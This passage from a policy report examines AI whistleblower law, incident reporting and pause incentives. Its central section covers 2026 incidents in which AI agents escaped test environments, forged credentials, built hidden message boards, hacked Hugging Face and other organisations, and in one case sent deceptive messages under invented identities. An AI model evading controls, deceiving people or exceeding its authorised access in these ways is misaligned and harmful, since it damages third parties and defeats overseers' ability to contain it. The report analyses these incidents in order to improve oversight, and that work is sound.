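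Gitau and colleagues identify a weakness in how the federal bill treats dangers that break no law. The bill protects a report about the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to such a danger, so the worker may have to prove both that the danger exists and that the response was inadequate. A company could hold one meeting about a dangerous test result and claim it had responded appropriately. Gitau and colleagues would delete the wording, because no other federal whistleblower law has such a requirement and courts could take years to define it. Supporters might say that it gives managers a fair chance to fix a problem first.

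They would also protect workers who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal, and would presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. Under the present text, a company could threaten a foreign researcher's visa, and they want the bill to forbid this explicitly. They do not oppose the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI takes a similar view in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, where he says he sees no downside to the bill and that at most it "doesn't go far enough".

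### A worked case

An evaluator works in California for a large frontier developer. The company's published framework promises a cyberattack test before training passes a certain point. She learns that managers skipped the test and kept training. She could tell a regulator, a journalist or someone at a rival developer.

#### If she tells a regulator

The employee is best protected if she reports to California's attorney general. SB 53 covers that report because her job is to assess catastrophic risks and she is reporting that the company violated its framework. Labor Code 1102.5 also protects it, and would protect a report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53's whistleblower provision does not name.

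An employee's report may contain trade secrets, which are valuable information that the company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets her disclose them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she does so, she doesn't risk a trade-secret claim for including test schedules or training records as evidence. The immunity does not excuse accessing systems she has no right to use, so she should rely on documents she saw in her normal work. She should take only what she needs, and never the model's weights.

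The result changes with the facts:

- If the company made its promise only in a blog post, she would have to report a danger instead of a violation, and the trade-secret immunity might not cover her, because it requires a suspected violation of law.
- If she works in New York, she can report the danger under the state's general law. Normally she must first make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, but she can skip that step in some cases, such as when she reasonably fears that managers will destroy evidence.
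- If she works in Paris, she can report to the AI Office. The AI Act itself requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so skipping a test may break EU law as well as the company's promise.
- If she works for an outside evaluation organisation, the trade-secret immunity still applies to her, but California's employment laws would not normally stop the developer from ending her access.

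The federal bill would add less than she might expect, because it covers violations of federal law and the skipped test violates a state law. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to include state AI laws and to add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients. Until then, she would have to rely on the bill's provision on dangers, which raises the awkward question about the company's response.

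#### If she tells a journalist

None of the American laws in the table protects a private-sector employee who goes straight to the press. The company could dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The trade-secret immunity would not help her, because it covers confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers. A federal employee such as Chambers is freer to speak to a newspaper than an AI evaluator is.

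She would keep some protection if she had told the attorney general first. The company could not lawfully punish her for that report, but it would say it had dismissed her for the newspaper article. She would then have to show that the earlier report was also a reason.

Under the EU directive, an evaluator whose company skipped a test could go public if she had already reported to an authority and it had not taken appropriate action, normally within three months. She could go public immediately if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the public was in imminent danger or that the authority would probably not deal with the report. In either case, the disclosure would be lawful even if it included trade secrets. Gitau and colleagues recommend a similar rule for the United States. The rule would need careful limits, because an article that explained how a model attacks a network could help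 criminals. The evaluator can usually make her point by revealing that the company skipped the test, without describing what the model can do.

#### If she tells a rival developer

No law in the table protects an employee who warns a rival's safety team, even though that team might be able to act on her warning within hours. The American laws and the federal bill cover reports to public authorities and to people inside her own company. The EU directive covers public disclosures, but a private message to a competitor is not public. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats would not protect her either, because a skipped test is not a technical sign of an attack.

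Her legal risk depends on what she disclosed. The fact that the company skipped a test is probably not a trade secret, though her contract may still forbid her from sharing it. The model's test scores, training data and training schedule are probably trade secrets, and the company could sue her for revealing them. Passing them to a competitor can be a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors would have to prove that she intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and that she knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. A genuine safety warning should not meet that standard, but a jury might doubt her motives if she had recently applied for a job at the competitor.

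The rival also risks a lawsuit for acquiring information that it knew an employee had no right to share, so its lawyers would probably keep the message away from the engineers who could use it.

An employee who wants other developers warned would do better to report to the attorney general and let officials warn them, but California has no procedure for officials to do so. A legislature could solve the problem by adding an approved mutual auditor to the list of people whom staff may tell. The auditor could check the employee's claim and send a notice without revealing who made it. The Right to Warn signatories' independent organisation could have done the same, and the companies could agree to such an arrangement by contract without a new law.

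### Evidence from finance

The best evidence on whether protections and rewards lead to more useful reports comes from finance. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the SEC did. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee said that they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

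The same study suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. These rewards are often available in health care because the government pays for much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in the sample, compared with 14% in other industries, though other differences between the industries could explain the gap. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that employees exposed a larger share of frauds after Sarbanes-Oxley gave them more job protection, but the sample covered only the law's first two years.

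Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested the effect of rewards more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, using federal appeals court rulings that changed the financial incentive to sue under the False Claims Act. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled. If the money had mainly attracted weak claims, both shares should have fallen.

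Job protection seems to encourage reporting when it reduces what a worker stands to lose. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints after their state raised unemployment benefits. Those benefits would do little to reassure someone who risks losing $2 million in equity.

Figures from advocates show the scale of reward schemes but not their effect. Kohn, Kohn and Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, published by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, credits whistleblowers' tips with nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the civil fraud money that the US government recovered from 1987 to 2023. Investigators might have found some of those frauds without the tips.

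Rewards also bring in many reports that somebody has to sort. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when a tip leads to penalties above $1 million. It received about 3,000 tips in fiscal year 2012, the programme's first full year, and almost 25,000 in 2024. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips.

Grassley's bill offers no rewards, and a share of the fines under current AI laws would be small. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Congress could set a fixed reward instead, but it would need another way to decide which reports deserved one.

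The SEC's whistleblower programme may already cover some broken pause commitments. If a developer falsely told investors that it had run every safety test it promised, and the truth would have mattered to them, the statement could be securities fraud. An employee who reported it to the SEC would have federal protection against retaliation, including double back pay, and could earn a reward if the penalties were large enough. Developers that sell shares to the public will have to tell investors more about their safety practices, and their staff will be among the few people able to check those statements.

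## How reporting worked in the incidents of 2026

Between January and July 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the computer systems of outside organisations without permission. In most of these cases, someone was testing the model's hacking ability and had switched off some of its safeguards. No binding rule required the developers to warn one another, so whoever sent a warning chose how to send it.

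### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with its safeguards on, and a research prototype it never meant to release. Agents running on these models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

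| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test can continue |
| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software server, and take the server offline |
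| July 6–7 | OpenAI reports the flaw to the server software's maker, JFrog, and restarts its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again by a new route |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
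| July 19 | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own network leads responders to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff then switched to an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its less restricted security models only after the two companies had linked the attack to OpenAI's models. Developers could arrange such access in advance for organisations that their models might harm.

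In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. That is true of the activity inside OpenAI's network on July 19, but it took both companies to connect that activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face then confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

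After that, OpenAI acted quickly, informing the victim the same day and the public a day later. It also said it was notifying the owners of other services where agents had used leaked credentials. Its account of the initial response does not mention any government agency. Anthropic received its warning through the public post.

#### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem more than six weeks before the attack. The June 27 responders worked out that agents were using the message board to move through the network, but judged that the test could continue. When different signs appeared on July 5, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board.

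A whistleblower law would not have helped here, because there is no sign that anyone hid the observation. OpenAI lacked a rule for reporting it to someone who had the authority to stop the test and knew enough to see why it should stop.

The missed warnings may have affected the model as well as the victim. The prototype was in training during weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet, and its agents built a second board on July 8, after OpenAI had closed the first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting past restrictions. A pause in late May might have kept the model from learning some of these habits, though this is conjecture.

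OpenAI has since written a stricter rule, under which software that reads the models' reasoning and actions should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On July 19, by comparison, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. The rule would also have reversed the June 27 decision if that alert had counted as severe, because it was genuine. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate knowing what to look for.

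Outside reviewers had little chance to examine the earlier decisions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to analyse the attack, but only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). The missed warnings in May, June and early July all came before that week.

### Anthropic's review and a warning that came back to OpenAI

OpenAI's public post set off a chain of warnings that led, eight days later, to OpenAI being warned about its own models. The link between the companies was Irregular, a security firm that tests models' hacking ability for several frontier developers.

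| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI publishes its first account of the Hugging Face attack |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts searching the records of its hacking tests for similar escapes, and stops all such tests the same day |
| July 24 | Anthropic finds that its models have broken into three organisations, all during tests involving Irregular |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
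| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI that OpenAI's models have broken into a real website during one of its tests |
| July 30 | Anthropic tells the public |
| August 4 | OpenAI tells the public about the Irregular incident |

According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one test, the model was supposed to attack a fictional company, but a real website had the same name, and the model attacked that website.

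The incidents went back to April, and nobody involved had noticed them. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published. An automated system at PyPI, a public library of software packages, removed a harmful package that one model had uploaded, but only after 15 systems had run it. The removal did not lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic.

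Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six that had caused harm. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledged that before July it had generally reviewed only a sample of the records of such runs after the event. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to Anthropic in August to ask what it knew. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) argued that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before July 23, or whether it had reported any escape in the past year to a government body. It is therefore unclear whether any government heard from Anthropic before the public did.

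#### A fourth incident and a corrected explanation

Anthropic's first search missed some records. In August, before an outside review by METR had begun, staff assembling material for it found that the tests in those records had also had internet access, and that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems during one of them in January. The same partner had built that test too. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious, and disclosed the January break-in, the fourth case, in September.

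Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In its later assessment, it concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence to the contrary and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When it reran part of the most worrying case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model largely carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose quickly.

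The correction matters because it changes what other developers would look for. A developer that read the July account would check whether its test environments were connected to the internet. After reading the later account, it would also test whether its models ignore signs that they are doing real damage, and might review how it trains them. The July account presented a provisional cause too confidently, but because it came out quickly, other developers could begin checking that month.

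### Whether Irregular warned its other clients

Irregular warned at least one other developer, OpenAI, two days after hearing from Anthropic and a day before Anthropic's public statement. In a post of August 4, OpenAI (2026) added that Irregular had also communicated about related incidents involving other developers. A mutual auditor would act similarly, although Irregular had not discovered the problem itself and had no authority to make anyone pause.

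It is harder to establish when Meta and Google heard. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, confirms that the shared-name incident involved "a few of our customers" but gives no dates for Irregular's warnings to them. Irregular says the affected parties had been notified and that it timed the post to follow public comments from all relevant customers. Earlier in August, its spokesperson declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

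A commercial tester has good reason to let its clients announce incidents first, because it depends on them for work and holds their secrets. But a developer that had not been affected, or that used a similar test elsewhere, had to wait for those clients to finish their announcements. The contract clause Alaga and Schuett suggest for auditors would avoid this conflict if it also let a tester tell all its clients about faults in its own test environment.

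#### Meta

Journalists revealed the Meta case. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems during a test with Irregular. She cited people familiar with the matter. Some of them may have been employees, but outsiders cannot tell. Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

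Of the 2026 break-ins, this case comes closest to a disclosure by insiders. It has not been established who detected the intrusion, when the victim learned of it, or whether Meta had planned to announce it. Meta confirmed the intrusion six days after Anthropic's disclosure, so Meta may have been preparing its own statement.

#### Google

The Google incidents took place in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, relayed the news that Google had confirmed its Gemini model hacked three companies. Google seems to have confirmed this around the end of September, about four months after the events.

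That delay has two possible explanations. If Irregular warned Google at about the same time as OpenAI, Google said nothing publicly for roughly two months. If Irregular discovered Google's incidents only later, its first investigation was incomplete, which would also explain why it believed in August that all the relevant customers had spoken. The remedy would be a duty on developers to disclose in the first case and a more thorough search by the tester in the second. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing when Google learned of the incidents.

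#### A government tester

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, began a hacking test on July 25. It gave models from two developers internet access so that they could download tools. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute counted 19 unauthorised events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. The Record named Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had invented online identities and sent deceptive messages to real software developers.

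The institute told OpenAI on August 3, six days after detecting the problem, and published a technical report the next day. It also notified the people and platforms affected, according to a later article in The Record about Irregular. Irregular's own post was much less detailed than the institute's report. The institute found its problem in three days, while the fault at Irregular went unnoticed for months. Luck may explain part of the difference, because large data transfers are easier to notice than one login to a stranger's website.

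### The Medicare case

Another OpenAI case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on June 18, and Australia received notice 84 days later, on September 10.

Those 84 days include the time OpenAI took to detect the access and the time it then took to report it. Only the second period is a delay in reporting that reflects a decision to wait. The length of each period is unknown because the date when someone at OpenAI first learned of the access is not established.

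On July 28, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face attack, so it had either not yet found the Medicare access or judged it less serious. It notified Australia 44 days later. If OpenAI already knew about the access on July 28, it delayed notice for those 44 days. If it found the access in early September while working through its logs, it was slow to detect the access but told Australia within days.

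It is also not established who first noticed the access, or whether a staff member or journalist played any part.

### What the legal deadlines would have required

The reporting laws had little effect on either of OpenAI's cases. The table applies the deadlines described earlier. For Medicare, it shows the earliest day OpenAI could have learned of the access and still have met each deadline on September 10.

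| Rule | Did it apply? | Hugging Face: report due, counting from July 20 | Medicare: earliest date of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | In force, but probably not triggered, because nobody is known to have died or suffered injury | August 4 | August 26 |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | Not in force until 2027 | July 23 | September 7 |
| EU Code of Practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably for Hugging Face; uncertain for Medicare | July 25 | September 5 |

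California's law could still have covered the Hugging Face attack under its deception clause. The agents forged credentials to get past OpenAI's controls, and the test asked them to attack assigned targets, not their developer's network. A regulator would have to show that this was deception and that it materially increased a catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that the agents were taking the shortest route to a test score.

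The EU's Code is more likely to apply, because OpenAI has signed it and a breach can be reportable even if nobody is injured. One of the two models was a commercial product, although the prototype that did most of the damage was not. OpenAI published a blog post on July 21, within the five-day deadline, but this did not count as a report to the AI Office. The Commission could not yet fine a developer for a late report.

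Both reporting deadlines could have fallen before the attack on Hugging Face. On July 5 OpenAI's responders knew that agents had seized administrator control of a company server. If that counted as a serious breach, the EU report was due on July 10, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8. A regulator could hardly have prevented the attack in the day or two that remained. But someone at OpenAI would have had to explain in writing what the agents had done, and might have asked why the hacking tests had already restarted.

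None of these rules requires a company to tell a foreign government that a model has entered its systems. Even a report made to California on time would have reached Australia only if an official had decided to forward it.

### How long detection and notice took

Separating the two kinds of delay shows that the companies took much longer to discover incidents than to report them.

| Case | From event to discovery | From discovery to notifying the victim | From discovery to the developer's public statement |
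|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days to connect the attack to OpenAI | Same day; the victim already knew | 1 day |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Up to about three months | 3 days; one victim took longer to reach | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | About seven months | Not established | Between one and six weeks |
| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Not established | Not established | 6 days after Irregular's notice |
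| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Google | Not established | Not established | About four months after the event |
| Medicare | Part of 84 days | The rest of the 84 days | Not established |

If a law had required notice within 24 hours, the victims of Anthropic's first three incidents would have learned of them two days sooner. With continuous monitoring of the tests, they might have learned three months sooner. Deadlines help more when a company knows about an incident and keeps quiet, and the table's empty cells for Meta and Google leave open the possibility that this happened there.

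The table may also make the industry look more prompt than it is, because companies are more likely to publish dates that reflect well on them. It leaves out undisclosed incidents. Irregular estimates that incidents of this kind occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a developer that runs only a few thousand tests and finds nothing has learned little about whether its models would do the same.

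### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work during the year. Anthropic had done so before any incident became public.

| When | What stopped | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discards three days of training on Mythos Preview and resumes from an earlier version | Its own monitoring showed the model learning to cheat |
| April, for about a month | Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks while it repairs them | Faulty tasks were multiplying faster than staff could check them |
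| From July 19 | OpenAI stops the hacking test, then by July 25 all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it | An alert in its own network, then the link to Hugging Face |
| From July 23 | Anthropic stops its hacking tests, internal ones briefly and external ones for longer | Its own findings, in a review that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted |
| Summer, for several weeks | Anthropic stops higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | The Irregular and UK incidents |
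| August, for two weeks | OpenAI stops some of its training | The Hugging Face attack and concern about its safeguards |

By the time Anthropic announced the pause on August 31, it had resumed most of the affected training. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal a temporary halt. OpenAI was also holding back some work on Astra in late August, and Casar wrote on September 2 that OpenAI had put its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards. According to Amodei, no incident prompted Anthropic's later delay to pretraining.

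Only one of these pauses was due in large part to a rival's notice. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin a review, and Anthropic stopped its tests after finding signs that its own models had reached the internet. This is close to the sequence recommended earlier for notices between developers, and it took two days without any contract. Nothing suggests that Anthropic would have stopped its tests if the first search had found nothing.

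The other pauses resulted from each company's own monitoring, incidents or evidence, or from a tester's report about that company's models. No developer in these cases halted training because a rival's similar model had proved dangerous, as coordinated pausing would require. The warnings changed how companies tested their models more than how fast they built them. Anthropic drew on OpenAI's account when it strengthened its test environments, and both companies set out to tighten their rules for outside testers. Semafor reported that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests.

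Stopping the tests also meant that for several weeks Anthropic's outside partners ran no hacking evaluations on its unreleased models. If a company halts its tests but keeps training, it may unknowingly pass the point at which it promised to stop. A commitment should therefore prohibit training past the stage at which an evaluation was due if safety problems have interrupted that evaluation.

OpenAI's experience shows that even a determined company cannot stop a model instantly. On July 20 it linked the attack to its agents. It reported that the prototype's family of models was shut down by July 23, and it halted the remaining training and use on July 25. On July 29 it found another version from the same family still running. A developer that promises to pause within a day needs an up-to-date list of every copy of a model, every model derived from it and every job that uses any of them.

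## Giving companies a reason to report

Most of the 2026 disclosures were voluntary, and a company with a pause commitment has strong reasons to stay silent. Reporting a dangerous finding may require it to stop an expensive training run. The report also gives regulators, customers and victims evidence to use against it.

### When reporting is cheaper than concealment

A company that looks only to its own costs reports a danger when

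C + R < q × L

- C is the cost of pausing.
- R is the legal exposure that the report creates.
- q is the chance that a concealed danger comes out anyway.
- L is the company's loss if it does.

The left side is what the company expects to pay if it reports, and the right side is its average loss if it conceals. Suppose, with invented figures in millions of dollars, that C is 300, R is 50 and L is 2,000. Reporting then costs 350. Concealment costs 200 on average if q is 0.1, so the company conceals, but 400 if q is 0.2, so it reports. The company switches to reporting when q rises above 0.175, which is 350 divided by 2,000.

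Laws and agreements can change each of these figures:

| Change | C | R | q | Cost of reporting | Average cost of concealing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 50 | 0.1 | 350 | 200 | Conceals |
| Better whistleblower protection | 300 | 50 | 0.2 | 350 | 400 | Reports |
| Safe harbour that removes all legal exposure | 300 | 0 | 0.1 | 300 | 200 | Conceals |
| Rivals pause as well | 100 | 50 | 0.1 | 150 | 200 | Reports |

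Whistleblower protection raises q by making each person who knows the secret more likely to reveal it. If ten employees know, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 9.6%. If protection raises each person's chance to 2%, the chance of at least one report rises to 18.3%, which is enough to change the company's decision. Outsiders also raise q. AI companies admitted some of the 2026 breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

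A safe harbour is a legal rule that lowers R by shielding a company from specified liability if it meets stated conditions. In the example, even complete immunity does not give the company enough reason to report when q is 0.1, because most of the cost of reporting comes from the pause.

C is lower when rivals pause too, because much of the cost of stopping alone comes from falling behind competitors. In September 2026 the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws called on developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that third parties would verify (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). Each company would still pay for idle computers and delayed products, and they would have to solve the antitrust problems described earlier.

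#### What the condition leaves out

The condition includes only the company's losses. If concealment carried a 1% chance of a disaster costing the public $100 billion, the public's expected loss would be $1 billion, five times the company's expected loss when q is 0.1. L also cannot exceed what the company is worth.

Besides reporting or concealing the danger, the company can pause quietly. This avoids R, but its rivals never hear of the danger. The company can also avoid running the test, as Kolt and colleagues warned, so developers need a duty to look for dangers as well as to report them. OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

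Finally, managers decide whether to report, and their interests differ from the company's. An executive who expects to leave before the truth comes out has little reason to worry about L.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

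The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines American pilots, started a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could ground them, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, mostly with FAA money, and has no power to punish anyone who reports.

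Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can send reports. NASA's analysts read each one and may call the reporter for details. They then remove names and other identifying information, and return the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it, date-stamped as proof of the report. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, publishes a monthly bulletin and adds reports to a public database.

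#### Immunity and exclusions

An FAA regulation forbids the agency to use a report, or information derived from it, to punish the reporter. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
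- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The ban on using reports does not cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA forwards to the responsible authorities with the names still on them. The immunity applies only to FAA penalties, so an employer or an injured passenger can still take action.

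#### Whether it works

The system receives about 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It is harder to show that the system has prevented accidents, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't measure how often a hazard occurs.

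Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made air traffic controllers' reports confidential, exempted reporters from punishment and made it an offence not to report. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, so they had evidently been leaving many incidents unreported. Because Denmark changed several rules at once, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from immunity and how much from the new duty to report.

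#### What carries over to AI developers

A pilot who reports a mistake does not normally ground her airline's fleet, so immunity removes most of what she fears. An AI developer that reports a dangerous finding may still have to pause, even with immunity. Anonymity is also much harder with half a dozen leading developers than with hundreds of thousands of pilots.

| Feature | Use for AI developers |
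|---|---|
| A recipient that cannot punish | Carries over; a mutual auditor or a separate government office could receive reports |
| Removing names | Works poorly for companies, because a test result or a model's level of ability may identify the sender; works better for staff at a large company |
| Limits on using the report as evidence | Carries over, and matters more because the sender is easy to identify |
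| A short deadline | Carries over, but ten days is too long for an urgent danger |
| Excluding accidents | Needs changing, because other developers most need to hear about escapes that did damage |
| A clean record for five years | Needs changing, because a developer with many incidents could lose protection when its reports matter most; it could instead have to show that it fixed earlier faults |

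The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is a closer precedent for companies. An airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it reports the violation before the FAA finds out, stops it immediately and agrees with the agency on a lasting fix.

The programme has also shown how a safe harbour can fail. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the programme to disclose that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying them for several days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge, and inspections later found cracks in six. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million. A developer that claims protection because it has paused should therefore have to prove the pause to someone other than its usual supervisor.

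### Legal action after OpenAI's disclosures

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In August a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Altman that the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, citing "facts already in the public record" (City & State PA, 2026). Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). Alabama issued its own subpoena under its deceptive trade practices law (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, 2026).

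The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation. Myrow says it began after the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role. If Axios is right, OpenAI's disclosure did not cause the investigation, though it may have given the FTC more to ask about.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. In letters to Anthropic, Casar raised the subject of missing reports but made no legal claim.

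#### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks beyond Hugging Face, and invited anyone with information to come forward. That invitation raises q in the condition above.

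On November 16 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. Reuters called it the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that its unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

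The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says the company had publicly reported 27 such incidents, but cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, which would lower q.

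OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

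California wants court orders to make OpenAI's testing safer, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total penalties. But a court could count misleading statements to consumers separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted more than 200,000 violations. A company deciding whether to report can therefore make only a rough guess at R.

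#### Whether any claim concerns a late or missing report

California does not allege in either of its two claims, as IBTimes UK describes them, that OpenAI missed a legal deadline for reporting an incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state had said the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Mission Local added that the law did not cover that summer's Anthropic and Meta incidents either. The governor's spokesperson replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed.

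The gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 could still matter in court. If OpenAI reassured the public about its testing while leaving out most of its failures, the omission could help show that the reassurance was misleading. But a company could avoid a deception claim like this by saying nothing. A clear duty to report would remove that option.

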